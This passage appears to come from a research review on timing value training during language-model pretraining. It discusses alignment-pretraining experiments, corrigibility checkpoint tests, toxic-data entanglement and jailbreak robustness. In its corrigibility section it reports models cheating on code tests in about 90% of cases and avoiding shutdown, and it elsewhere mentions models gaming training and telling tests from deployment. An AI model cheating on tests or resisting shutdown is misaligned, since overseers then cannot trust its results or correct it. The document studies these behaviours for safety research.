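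Two experiments suggest that accepting correction can be separated from other knowledge and goals. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a model trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out chose the misaligned action in 31% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for a model trained on unfiltered text. Guessing would give about 50%, so a model that had read little about AI still leaned towards the acceptable choice. But the filter removed negative portrayals of AI as well as useful information, and each question stated both options.

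*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to rewrite an agent's goal so that the agent accepts changes to that goal. The researchers asked three capable language models to write code that passed a set of tests, and the models cheated in about 90% of cases. When the prompt gave them the rewritten goal, they still tried to pass the tests but did not try to avoid being shut down for cheating. A model can evidently be willing to be shut down even when its goal is bad, which is much of the reason for wanting it to be willing. But these models had finished training and could follow a sophisticated instruction, so the result doesn't show how early a model could learn the same attitude.

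### A checkpoint test for oversight

No published study appears to have tracked how a model's concept of AI oversight or its willingness to accept correction develops during pretraining. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes recent shutdown research as work on frontier models. Its own method inserts shutdown requests into records of existing tasks, and early checkpoints could not carry out those tasks. Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that developers should try to shape character in the earliest stages of pretraining, but all four traits they traced are familiar from human life. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) tracked a form of self-knowledge through the training of Pythia 1.4B, probing the model every 5,000 steps. The signal was absent at the start of training, and it was stronger in larger models. But it concerned the model's grasp of facts, which a model could have without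 knowing that it is an AI.

A direct test could start from public checkpoints of OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, which *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used to compare when models of different sizes acquire simple skills. Researchers would take about 20 checkpoints of each model, most of them early, and briefly train a copy of each checkpoint on the same set of varied documents. The documents would describe an invented AI system, Tarn, that stops when its operator tells it to and accepts retraining. Each copy would then continue new stories in which an operator interrupts Tarn during a job not mentioned in the documents. The onset would be the first checkpoint whose copy usually has Tarn stop.

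Two more sets of documents would show why a copy failed. One would give the same attitudes to a human apprentice, and the other would give Tarn an arbitrary habit, such as answering in German. If a copy handled both but failed on oversight, it would probably lack the AI-specific part of the concept. If it failed on all three, it would more likely be unable to act on descriptions at all. Researchers should also ask each copy what the documents said, because recall and use may develop at different times. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) used a similar method, checking when each fact became available in several tasks across 105 checkpoints. A last set of prompts would address the model as "you" and mention only Tarn's maker, to test whether the model applies the description to itself.

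Researchers would have to estimate q from the same checkpoints. They could train another copy to accept correction in scenes from training and resist it in scenes from ordinary use, then test how often it responds correctly to new scenes. This would measure the model's ability to tell the two settings apart, even if it has no tendency to evade oversight. An easier substitute would be the questions in the Situational Awareness Dataset about whether a model is being tested or in use, which *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes.

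One run of each model would not be enough. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that the same capability can appear at different points in training by chance, and that it appears earlier on average in larger models. A gap between the two onsets in a single run could therefore be due to chance. The learning rate would also need to be controlled, because it usually falls during pretraining. If each copy kept its checkpoint's rate, the same documents would change a late copy less than an early one. The late copy could then look less able to learn the value only because its updates were smaller.

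## Does the same value training work better early or late?

Three research groups have given otherwise similar models the same kind of value text at different stages of training. Late value text taught models to refuse harmful requests about as well as early value text, and sometimes better. Early value text worked better when models had to choose between actions in situations their training didn't cover. None of the experiments tests the objection directly, because none confines value text to the period before moral concepts form.

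### How the experiments vary the timing

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. Until then, the models trained only on text without harmful material. The safety data consisted of harmful web pages that another model had rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. In a second set of runs, the researchers also scattered a special marker through harmful passages as a warning.

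Minder and colleagues used the first-person moral reflections described earlier. For the early version, they spread the reflections throughout pretraining. For the late version, they trained the model on ordinary text for 90% of the run, then went back to the same documents with the reflections inserted and trained it to predict only the reflections. By the end, both versions had learned from the same tokens. A third version got the reflections at both stages, so it trained on each one twice. Two other models got no reflections, and one of these also learned nothing from the harmful documents.

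In *Alignment Pretraining*, the value text describes AI systems that face a high-stakes choice and act well. One model was trained on these documents throughout pretraining and midtraining, where they made up about 1% of the text. A second was trained on them only in midtraining, and a third only in an extra stage after midtraining, where they made up half of the text.

| | Sam and colleagues | Minder and colleagues | *Alignment Pretraining* |
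|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion and 3 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Tokens before post-training | 600 billion | 100 billion and 500 billion | 550 billion, plus 1 billion in the extra stage |
| Value text starts after | 0%, 20% or 60% | 0% or 90% | 0%, 91% or nearly 100% |

Within each experiment, every model went through the same post-training.

### Refusing harmful requests

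Sam and colleagues measured how often their models complied with harmful requests. They first used ordinary sampling, in which the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely. The models that started training on safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, both before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on maths problems, which can weaken refusals even though the problems are harmless. After this, the model that started safety data at 20% was the safest.

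They also tried a safety-aware decoding method that uses the warning marker. It keeps ten candidate continuations at a time and drops the half that are most likely to produce the marker next. With this method, the model that had seen safety data from the first token was the safest at all three stages. It had the most practice linking the marker to harmful text, so its warnings were probably more reliable. But the decoding method filters out much of the harmful text, so the result is better evidence of the model's ability to recognise harm than of its values.

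Against attacks tailored to each model, the models with later starts were clearly more robust under safety-aware decoding, but timing made no noticeable difference under ordinary sampling.

Linear probes also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly when safety data started earlier, especially with the marker. But the models with the cleanest separation were not the safest under ordinary sampling, so representing harm better did not make models more likely to avoid it. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that finished chat models represent harm separately from refusal.

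Sam and colleagues suggest that safety data at the very start of training may interfere with learning basic language and leave the model with "shallow safety heuristics", while later safety data could build on concepts the model already has. This is close to the objection to early value training, but it is a hypothesis they did not test. Their capability results show little sign of interference. The model with the earliest start averaged 37.2% on standard benchmarks, compared with 35.6% for the model with the 60% start and 36.1% for the model that never received safety data. Models with earlier starts were also slightly more likely to answer harmless requests.

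Minder and colleagues likewise found that late value text is enough to make a model resist jailbreaks. They measured attack success rate, which is how often a model complies with harmful requests under adversarial prompting. For most of their tests, they counted an attack as successful if any of five answers complied. All three versions trained with reflections did better than the two trained without them. The two that received reflections at the end did better than the one that received them only throughout training, and the version that received them both throughout and at the end had an average attack success rate of 12%. Most of the differences came from the harder tests, since the five models' average rate ranged from under 1% on the easiest test to 45% on the hardest.

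They suspect that recent practice with reflections strengthens the refusals a model then learns in post-training. If so, a model does not need to learn refusal from the beginning. For this one behaviour, the results support the mildest conclusion from the objection, that starting early gains little.

### Choosing well in unfamiliar situations

Refusing a request is a narrow skill, so Minder and colleagues also tested something closer to a value by giving their models dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, an AI finds that somebody has fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report this or hide it so that patients can keep taking the drug. A model's score is the share of dilemmas in which it prefers an action labeled risky, such as deceiving people or seeking power. The training data did not target these dilemmas. Many of the original risk labels were unreliable,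 so the researchers kept only the dilemmas whose labels they judged correct. The models ranked the same with or without the excluded dilemmas.

They also wrote 678 questions about their constitution, the list of principles behind the reflections. Each question has four options, only one of which follows the constitution. They classed 217 as hard because a small reference model usually got them wrong. The table shows the early version's lead over the late one after post-training.

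| Measure | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices in unseen dilemmas | About 4 points fewer | 19 points fewer |
| Hard constitution questions | About 7 points more correct | 14 points more correct |
| Attack success rate | Late version equal or slightly better | Late version equal or slightly better |

The larger late version did no better on the dilemmas than a model with no reflections. The larger early versions ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the other models favoured learning and creativity, which the constitution doesn't mention.

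Minder and colleagues conclude that the benefit of an early start grows with scale, but they compared only two sizes, and the larger models had both more parameters and more training text. The smaller models also scored only 26% to 37% on the constitution questions, where guessing gives 25%. A test that is too hard for all the smaller models can't show much difference between them, so the benefit may appear to grow partly because the larger models could do the test.

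The early advantage was largest in four categories of risk: deception, power-seeking, violations of privacy, and pursuing a measurable target at the expense of its purpose. It reversed in the category of actively resisting human changes to an AI's behaviour or goals, where the model with no special training did best. This would make sense if a model needs AI-specific concepts to value oversight and these concepts form late. But the constitution's six domains cover matters such as honesty, harm and wellbeing, and none is specifically about AI oversight, so the reflections may just have taught little about it.

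The early advantage was barely visible before post-training. At the end of pretraining, the larger early version answered 52.1% of the constitution questions correctly, compared with 49.3% for the model without reflections, a difference that could easily be chance. After post-training, the scores were 66.7% and 55.2%. On the dilemmas, the gap between the same two models grew from 2.8 points to 18.2. It grew this much only when the post-training answers used the same voice and principles as the reflections. The early value text apparently prepared the model to learn something from post-training without changing its choices much beforehand.

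A second round of reflections at the end of pretraining lowered the share of risky choices from 67.1% to 56.9% in the model that had seen reflections throughout, even before post-training, but had little effect on a model that had never seen them. This is the best evidence so far that early value text changes what a model learns from later value text, although the first model had by then seen every reflection twice.

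*Alignment Pretraining* also used questions with one aligned and one misaligned action. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned one.

| When the model read about well-behaved AIs | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
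| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Extra stage after midtraining only | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Before post-training, the value text worked better the later it came in training. After post-training, the model trained on it throughout did slightly better than the others. The midtraining version showed about half as much improvement as that model when given no instruction, and about 80% as much when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. The models ranked in the same order on a separate set of questions for which the researchers had written no documents.

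The results don't follow a simple trend over time, because the extra stage came last but did better than midtraining after post-training. Both models were trained on about 500 million tokens of value text. But value text made up half of the extra stage and only about 1% of midtraining, which may explain the difference in results.

The researchers also tried documents about AIs that behave badly. Before post-training, these made models behave worse, as expected, and the effect was again larger when the documents came later. After post-training, models trained on them late chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the model trained on none and 26.9% for the model trained on them throughout. One possible explanation is that long exposure gives a model a clear concept of bad behaviour, which post-training can then target. If so, the early text supplied a concept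 without making the attitude that came with it permanent, which counts against the worry that any bad early lesson will last.

### How early is early?

In OLMo 2 1B, a general distinction between good and bad acts formed within about 10 to 20 billion tokens. If other models need a similar amount of text, the share of a run that comes before the concept is

share = c / T

where c is 10 to 20 billion tokens and T is the length of the run.

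| Run | Share before the concept forms | Earliest delayed start |
|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues, small model | 10% to 20% | 90 billion tokens |
| Minder and colleagues, large model | 2% to 4% | 450 billion tokens |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 1.8% to 3.6% | 500 billion tokens |
| Sam and colleagues | 1.7% to 3.3% | 120 billion tokens |

The 20% start comes after 6 to 12 times as many tokens as the concept probably needs to form. By then, the model that received safety data from the first token had seen 120 billion tokens of the mixed text, at least 100 billion of them after the concept had probably formed. So waiting for the concept doesn't by itself explain why the 20% start did better under ordinary sampling. The objection could still explain it if the first 10 or 20 billion tokens did lasting damage, for example by teaching the model a proxy that it kept. But the cause could equally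 lie in the following 100 billion.

The same objection applies in reverse to the early advantage that Minder and colleagues found. Of the 2.7 billion tokens of reflections that their large model was trained on, only about 50 to 110 million came before the concept had likely formed. The other 96% or more could account for the whole benefit. In the small model, a larger share of the reflections came that early, and the advantage was smaller. This fits the objection, but the small model's general weakness could also explain it.

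The estimate depends on what text a model reads as well as how long it trains. Sam and colleagues kept harmful material out of the early part of their delayed runs, which may have made the models slower to form a concept of harm. It is less likely that they needed 120 billion tokens to form one, since even safe text contains many stories about kindness, unfairness and regret.

The answer also depends on which concept a value needs. OLMo 2 models took at least 300 billion tokens to start tracking what other people believe, and the 1-billion-parameter model never got better at it. Judging by that, a 3-billion-parameter model might finish a run of 500 billion tokens without a proper concept of misleading someone. It would then have seen almost all the reflections on honesty before it had the concept, yet deception was one of the categories in which the early version improved most.

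This result probably reflects dilemmas that are too easy, though it could be evidence against premise 1, that a value requires its concept. If an option openly describes hiding fabricated results, a model can recognise it as dishonest from the wording. The car seller's half-truth has no such clue, so a gain on cases like that would be much stronger evidence against the premise.

### What else differed between early and late

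In most of these comparisons, the models that started earlier also received more value text. Sam and colleagues, for example, gave one model safety data for the whole run and another for only the last 40%. They point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of data, so the amount can't fully explain the results. But more data might help while an early start hurts, and this design can't separate the two effects.

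The imbalance is larger in *Alignment Pretraining*. The model with value text throughout was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of it, 11 times as much as the late versions. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 2 points less often than the model with the extra stage, but the difference in the amount of text could easily account for that.

The same experiment gives a rough estimate of n, the amount of training needed to instil a value once the concept is there. Models mostly reached their final scores early in midtraining. The researchers tested them every 8.4 billion tokens, of which only about 84 million were value text. Even the full 500 million tokens of value text would be about 0.1% of the run, so n looks small enough to fit in a short interval. However, the test is easy, since a model may learn to pick the better of two written options long before it would act on the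 difference.

Minder and colleagues matched the amount of value text most carefully, but the learning rate still differed. In their large model, it rose for 3,000 steps, stayed at its peak, and then fell steadily to zero over the last 25,431 of 254,313 steps. The early version's reflections were spread evenly over all of this, so the average rate at which it learned them, as a share of the peak, was

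(0.5 × 3,000 + 225,882 + 0.5 × 25,431) / 254,313 ≈ 0.94

The late version learned all its reflections while the learning rate was falling from its peak to zero, so the rate averaged half the peak. The reflections were also more concentrated, spread over 72,895 steps. The lower rate could put late training at a disadvantage. But later steps at a low rate also do less to disturb what the model has just learned, which is one reason developers often save their best data for the end. It isn't clear which effect is stronger. A fairer test would give the reflections at the full rate late in the run, then lower the rate on ordinary text for both versions.

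Late training has an advantage because what a model reads last before a test tends to have a large effect. This probably explains why the extra stage in *Alignment Pretraining* brought misaligned choices down to 0.9% before post-training. After post-training, the rate rose to 15.2%, while the rate for the model that had read value text throughout rose only from 9.2% to 13.2%. Results from before post-training therefore overstate the value of starting late.

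Minder and colleagues may overstate the advantage of early training, depending on how long post-training lasts. They used about 145 million tokens, while the fine-tuning stage in *Alignment Pretraining* covered about 4 billion and was followed by preference training. A longer post-training might reduce the advantage of their early version, or it might weaken the effects of late training faster than those of early training and increase the advantage.

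Research on other kinds of data gives some reason to expect early lessons to last. Minder and colleagues cite *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by Baek and colleagues, among the evidence that early exposure helps a model adapt to a new domain and makes it more resistant to later fine-tuning. That study, which examines when to include fine-tuning data in pretraining, supports putting important material into pretraining, but it doesn't show that the first few per cent of pretraining is a good place for values.

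Finally, the differences could be partly due to chance, and none of the three groups measured how much their alignment scores vary from one training run to another. Sam and colleagues' error bands for ordinary sampling come from sampling the same models repeatedly. Minder and colleagues say their confidence intervals leave out variation between runs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which was too much compute for the researchers to repeat.

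The five large models in the reflection experiment are also not all independent. The version with reflections at both stages continues from a checkpoint of the early version, so the two share 90% of their pretraining. The late version shares its first 90% with the ordinary model in the same way. Each pair's similar behavior on the dilemmas is therefore unsurprising and doesn't count as a replication. The experiment effectively compares one long run with reflections to two without. A gap of 19 points still looks too large to be chance, given that all five small models scored within about 4 points of each other. The 4-point gap at the small scale could well be chance.

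### The missing early-only experiment

To test the objection, researchers need one model trained on value text only before the concept forms, and another trained on it only afterwards. Minder and colleagues released their data and pretraining checkpoints, and their runs with and without reflections use the same documents in the same order. Researchers could therefore switch between the two datasets at 20 billion tokens and leave everything else unchanged.

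| | No reflections after 20 billion tokens | Reflections after 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No reflections before | Ordinary model (exists) | Delayed start (missing) |
| Reflections before | Early only (missing) | Early version (exists) |

If value text has no effect before the model learns the concept, the early-only model should behave like the ordinary one, and the delayed start should match the early version. If the text does harm by entrenching a proxy, the delayed start should do better than the early version, especially on half-truths. If the text helps, the early version should beat the delayed start by more than the missing 4% of reflections would explain. Researchers could check this by adding the missing reflections later in the delayed run.

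The early-only model would go on to train on 480 billion tokens of ordinary text, and might forget what it learned from the reflections even if it had understood them. A fifth model would help rule this out. It would receive reflections only between 20 and 40 billion tokens, just after the concept is likely to have formed. It would train on about the same number of reflections, roughly 110 million tokens, and have nearly as long to forget them. If the fifth model kept some benefit and the early-only model kept none, the likely reason would be that the early-only model lacked the concept when it was trained on the reflections. If neither kept any benefit, the experiment would have shown forgetting and left the objection untested.

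The learning rate would be nearly equal for these two models. It rises from zero at the start of the run, so the first 20 billion tokens get about 85% of the peak rate on average, and the next 20 billion get the full peak rate. A shorter warmup would remove most of the difference.

Small models would take less compute, but the experiment would probably be uninformative, since the small models in the original study showed no clear effect on the dilemmas. A run with 3 billion parameters took about 6,300 GPU-hours. Training each of the five models three times would take 13 new runs, or about 82,000 GPU-hours, roughly as much as four runs took in *Alignment Pretraining*. All the models should have the same post-training, in the same voice as the reflections, because the early advantage on the dilemmas hardly appeared without it.

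Researchers would also have to probe every model for moral concepts during the first 20 billion tokens. The estimate that these concepts form after 10 to 20 billion tokens comes from a model that read ordinary text, and reading reflections on right and wrong might make them form earlier. If the early-only model had a usable concept after 5 billion tokens, it would have read most of its value text after forming the concept, and the experiment would need a shorter first window.

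## Can training data supply the concepts sooner?

Developers choose the text that a model learns from, so they may not have to wait for its moral concepts to form. The objection to early value training treats c, the point at which a concept is usable, as a consequence of capability. But a model also needs examples. Suppose it has to read k tokens of relevant text to form a concept, and relevant text makes up a share f of its training data. It then has to read k/f tokens in total. Suppose also that it can't form the concept before it has read m tokens of any kind, because it still lacks more basic skills such as grammar. As a rough estimate,

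c = max(m, k/f)

Raising the share of relevant text shortens the wait only while k/f is larger than m. Doubling the share halves the wait, but never to less than m.

Both cases seem to occur. In experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues on artificial text, a network trained without false statements never learned to separate true from false, so whether the concept formed depended on the text. But the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model never got better at tracking what people believe, while larger models trained on the same kind of text did, so a model that small may never reach m.

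The possible gain also differs between concepts. OLMo 2 1B formed a general distinction between good and bad acts so early that having it from the start would save very little training time. The larger models took far longer to learn to track beliefs. Text that taught them this sooner would help much more, provided it didn't also bring forward g, the point at which the model can game its training. Stories about cheated buyers are unlikely to bring g forward, but documents about how developers monitor AI systems might.

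### Teaching the basic categories first

Developers usually shuffle their training documents, so a model may read about a dilemma in medical ethics before it has read a simple story about a child who lies. Aydin and colleagues want to order the documents from simple to complex. For honesty, they would begin with definitions, move on to historical cases of corruption and their consequences, and finish with dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. They would also rewrite the text as the experience of a single narrator. In one example, the narrator reads the biography of a scientist who falsified data and reflects on how one lie required more. They expect this to make it harder for bad characters to become established in the model.

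Some advocates suggest a longer curriculum with four stages. The model would first read clear cases of harm, care, trust, deception and coercion, and then read about the same patterns in many settings so that it learns to ignore the names and details. The third stage would present cases where norms conflict, such as an honest remark that hurts someone. The last would describe admirable characters, to connect the values to a character who holds them.

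This plan assumes that early lessons also help a model learn more from the ordinary text it reads later. That text is full of betrayal, promises and mercy, but on this view a model without the basic categories would learn only the plots. If this is right, the benefit of the first stage should grow as the model reads more ordinary text.

Aydin and colleagues offer their curriculum as an idea to consider and report no experiments. In their reflection experiment, Minder and colleagues tested two other parts of Aydin's proposal: the first-person voice and the start at the first token. They did not order the documents by difficulty, and the reflections were as demanding at the beginning of the run as at the end. So the experiment doesn't show whether teaching simple categories first makes a concept form sooner or helps the model learn from later text.

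Definitions may be the wrong place to start. The model could learn only the wording, and a definition such as "honesty means telling the truth" would count the seller of the flooded car as honest, since the remark about one careful owner is true. A better first lesson might be a pair of stories, one about a lie and one about an honest mistake, with different endings that the model can predict only by tracking what each seller believes. This would still fail in a model too small to track beliefs.

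The source of the text matters too. Aydin and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model could rewrite the corpus for its successor. If that model overlooks half-truths, its stories about honesty will probably leave them out, and the new model will have fewer examples of them than human writing would have provided.

### What exposure to toxic text does

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data so that the model doesn't learn to write it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen et al., 2025) argues that this filtering can make toxicity harder to remove from the model later, because a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity less distinctly.

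Their explanation starts from the fact that a network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They measure how entangled feature i is by

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other features j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it coincides with another one or points exactly the opposite way. Some entanglement is unavoidable. With N features in M dimensions, the most entangled feature must score at least

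√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for, say, medical vocabulary, pushing a model away from toxicity will also make it worse at discussing medicine.

To see how training data affects how entangled features are, Li and colleagues trained tiny networks on sequences from three artificial sources. The networks had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, so the minimum entanglement was 0.43. When one source was rare, its features were more entangled than those of the other two. As that source's share of the data grew, the entanglement of its features fell towards the average for the others.

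They then pretrained language models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of cleaned web text, to which they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, and they trained two models on each mixture. The runs ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Model size stayed the same, so any difference had to come from the added text, but not necessarily from its toxicity. The models with 4chan posts also trained on more text in total, and no comparison model received the same amount of extra clean text.

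Training on 4chan data made toxicity slightly easier to read from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in a model whose training data included 25% 4chan than in one trained without it. The larger change was that more heads reached high accuracy. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to the best probe's direction, about 11 were toxic words in the model trained with 4chan data, compared with about 6 in the other. The model trained on clean text therefore already had a good part of the concept, perhaps because cleaned web text still contains plenty of hostility.

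The effect on behaviour was bigger. The table compares the clean model with the 10% model before and after steering, which here means shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as the model generates text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much steering damaged the model.

| Pretraining text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
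|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

At every steering strength, the model trained with 4chan data ended up less toxic than the clean one. However, medium and strong steering also damaged it more, so it is fairer to compare rows with a similar loss. Medium steering damaged the 4chan model about as much as strong steering damaged the clean one. At those settings, the 4chan model's toxicity on ToxiGen was 8, compared with 20 for the clean model. The two scored about the same on the other prompts, so the advantage there is doubtful.

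Preference training is closer than steering to how developers instil values, and there the benefit appeared on both tests. After the same preference training, toxicity on ToxiGen was 27.5 for the 10% model and 38.9 for the clean one, and on the other prompts it was 13.0 and 29.7. Fine-tuning on example answers improved each score by only about two points. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data and rose at higher proportions, although it stayed below the clean model's level.

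Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time, whatever data the model was trained on. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the other model, a difference of 15 requests that could easily be due to chance.

These runs were about as long as OLMo 2 1B took to form its general moral distinction, so they show what text can do to a concept early in training. But the models were compared only at the end of their runs. The concept was somewhat sharper after a similar amount of training, but nobody measured whether it had formed sooner. Toxicity is also mostly about abusive language. The car seller is polite, so training on 4chan would probably do little to help a model recognise what he is doing.

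### Does filtering remove the concept of harm?

A stronger worry is that a model trained on clean text will lack a concept of harm. Minder and colleagues trained one model that can help test this. They gave it no reflections and excluded from the loss the documents that a classifier rated as harmful, which made up 5.5% of the larger run. These documents stayed in the training stream, but each had its own training window, so excluding them from the loss was much the same as deleting them.

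The small models' scores on questions about the constitution don't suggest that filtering removed anything important. Guessing would give 25%.

| Small model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reflections throughout | 37% |
| Reflections throughout and again at the end | 36% |
| No reflections, harmful documents filtered out | 30% |
| Reflections at the end only | 28% |
| No reflections, no filtering | 26% |

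The filtered model did slightly better on these questions than the unfiltered one, though the gap is small enough to be chance. It should have done worse if the questions required a concept that comes from harmful documents. In the larger models, filtering also made little difference to priorities, and both models without reflections put privacy and freedom last. So filtering didn't supply the intended values or visibly remove any.

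Before post-training, the model that Sam and colleagues trained only on safe text complied with harmful requests more often than the other models did. This looks like better evidence for the worry, but that model had seen no examples of refusal, while the others had. It may have recognised the requests as harmful but never learned to decline them.

The filter in the reflection experiment was also too inaccurate to settle the question. When a stronger model rechecked 975 documents from the most severe category, it confirmed only 2.7% as severe and judged 61% harmless, including source code, spam and safety data sheets. Most documents in the two milder harmful categories also scored lower when rechecked. Minder and colleagues accepted these false alarms because they wanted to miss as little harmful text as possible, but they did not measure how much the classifier missed. Documents the classifier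 rated minimally or mildly harmful, about 18% of the total, also stayed in the training data. The model trained on the filtered data could have learned a great deal about harm from what was left.

The kind of text a filter removes probably matters more than the amount. If developers delete every guide to drying out a flooded car and altering its papers, the model becomes less useful to a swindler, but it can still learn from other text what a swindle is and how it hurts the buyer. If they instead delete every story about a cheated buyer, the model loses its examples of deception and might still learn from a repair manual how to dry a carpet. Filters for specific dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, work like the first filter, so evidence against removing toxic text in general doesn't count against them.

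Developers can also keep harmful text and label it. Using an existing method, Li and colleagues put a sentence before each training text labeling it toxic or non-toxic, then prompted the finished model with the non-toxic label. Toxicity on ToxiGen was 19.0, less than half the clean model's 41.4, but it hardly changed on the other prompts. A label encourages the model to distinguish toxic text from the rest, but unlike a reflection, it doesn't explain what is wrong with the text.

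### What the reflections supply

Reflections might help because they teach a model moral concepts, or because they attach concepts it would have learned anyway to the character that becomes the assistant. Minder and colleagues trained a small model on each of several variations of the design, and the results help distinguish these explanations.

| Change to the reflections | Constitution questions | Resistance to jailbreaks |
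|---|---|---|
| Written in the third person | Close to the model without reflections | Slightly better than without reflections |
| Replaced by summaries of the documents | Close to the model without reflections | Slightly better than without reflections |
| Kept, but with no training to predict the harmful documents | Close to the model without reflections | Slightly better than without reflections |
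| Only on harmful documents | Worse than the standard design | Worse than the standard design |
| Only on harmless documents | Worse than the standard design | Worse than the standard design |
| Placed at the end of each document | Clearly worse than the standard design | Marginally worse than the standard design |
| Replaced by first-person reasons for refusing | Worse than the standard design | Worse than the standard design |

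The summaries show that extra well-written text is not enough by itself. The third-person result is more informative about concepts. "The seller left the buyer believing that the car was sound, which was wrong" contains nearly all the moral information in "I would have told the buyer about the flood." If reflections worked mainly by teaching the concept of deception, the third-person version should have helped almost as much as the first-person one. It apparently did not, which suggests that the first-person voice matters because it ties the judgement to a speaker.

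The third-person reflections may still have sharpened the model's concepts. The constitution questions measure which action a model prefers, not how well it represents deception. Post-training also used first-person answers, so first-person reflections may have been better preparation for it. Probing these models would show whether the two kinds of reflection had different effects on the concept or only on the value.

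The results for one-sided reflections fit the idea that a model needs contrasting examples to learn a concept. If every reflection follows a harmful document, the model can predict disapproval each time without working out what was wrong, and if every reflection follows a harmless one, it can always predict approval. But the standard design split reflections equally between harmful and harmless documents, so each one-sided version had only about half as many reflections, which could also explain the drop.

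The third row and the 4chan experiment both suggest that a model gains something by learning to predict harmful text, but the evidence from the reflections is thin. Even the best small model did not score far above guessing, and the researchers appear to have trained each variant only once. Some variants also did better on other measures. For example, reasons for refusing lowered the share of risky choices in the dilemmas, though they did worse on everything else in the table.

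### Separating the text from the model's ability

A direct test would change only the order of the training text. Researchers could train a 1-billion-parameter model on the same 20 billion tokens three times, once with the documents shuffled, once with simple moral stories first and once with them last. Every billion tokens, they would probe each model with Reblitz-Richardson's context pairs, in which the circumstances decide whether the same act is good or bad. If the distinction formed sooner with the simple stories first, the order of the text would have moved c. If it formed at the same point in all three runs, the limit would probably be some more basic ability. Li and colleagues needed at most 12 hours on 16 GPUs for a run of about this length, so even several repetitions would take little compute.

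Researchers could use the same models to test whether teaching a model categories early helps it learn from later text. After the first 20 billion tokens, all three would continue training on identical ordinary documents. The other models should catch up if the early lessons only give a head start, but fall further behind if the lessons help the model that received them learn more from everything it reads afterwards.

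Training a model only on text at a school pupil's reading level would change what it knows rather than the order in which it learns. Such text has plenty of lying, sharing and punishment but little specialised knowledge. If the model learned to distinguish good acts from bad as early in training as a model trained on the open web, the concept would not depend on broad knowledge. Belief tracking would be more interesting to measure, because a 1-billion-parameter model that learned it from children's stories would show that OLMo 2 1B failed at least partly because of its training text, not just its size. Simple text might speed up all learning, though, because it has fewer words to learn, so researchers would also have to track a non-moral concept, such as tense, and check whether the model's learning of moral concepts sped up more.

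## Do values trained early stay shallow?

Advocates of early training say that values added in post-training form a thin layer that later training can strip away. Their own method may have the same weakness, especially if the model reads the value text before it has the concepts. "Shallow" can mean that a value is easily removed, that it is tied to surface wording, or that it is absent in unfamiliar situations. Each fault needs its own test. Suppose a developer has trained a model to write honest advertisements for used cars:

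| Meaning of "shallow" | What the model does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Easily removed | It mentions flood damage until it gets a little more training on ordinary sales copy | Train the model further and measure how much of the value is left |
| Tied to surface wording | It mentions the damage only if the request contains the word "honest" | Keep the situation the same and change the wording or format |
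| Absent in unfamiliar situations | It mentions flood damage in a car but not dry rot in a house | Use situations unlike those in training |

A value can have one of these faults without the others. For example, a fully trained assistant may refuse kinds of harmful requests that weren't in its training data, but still lose much of that habit after fine-tuning on harmless maths problems.

### Changing the wording

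Minder and colleagues tested whether their models' values depended on the chat format used in post-training. They replaced that format with a plain transcript that began with five factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France. Every model largely stopped refusing, but the models' answers to the constitution questions and the dilemmas barely changed. The early-trained models also kept their lead on values when the researchers disabled refusals inside the models.

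A model could also do well on the constitution questions by avoiding options that sound bad, so the researchers removed phrases such as "without telling her" from the wrong options. Of all their changes, this one increased the difficulty most, particularly for smaller models, which had evidently relied on such phrases.

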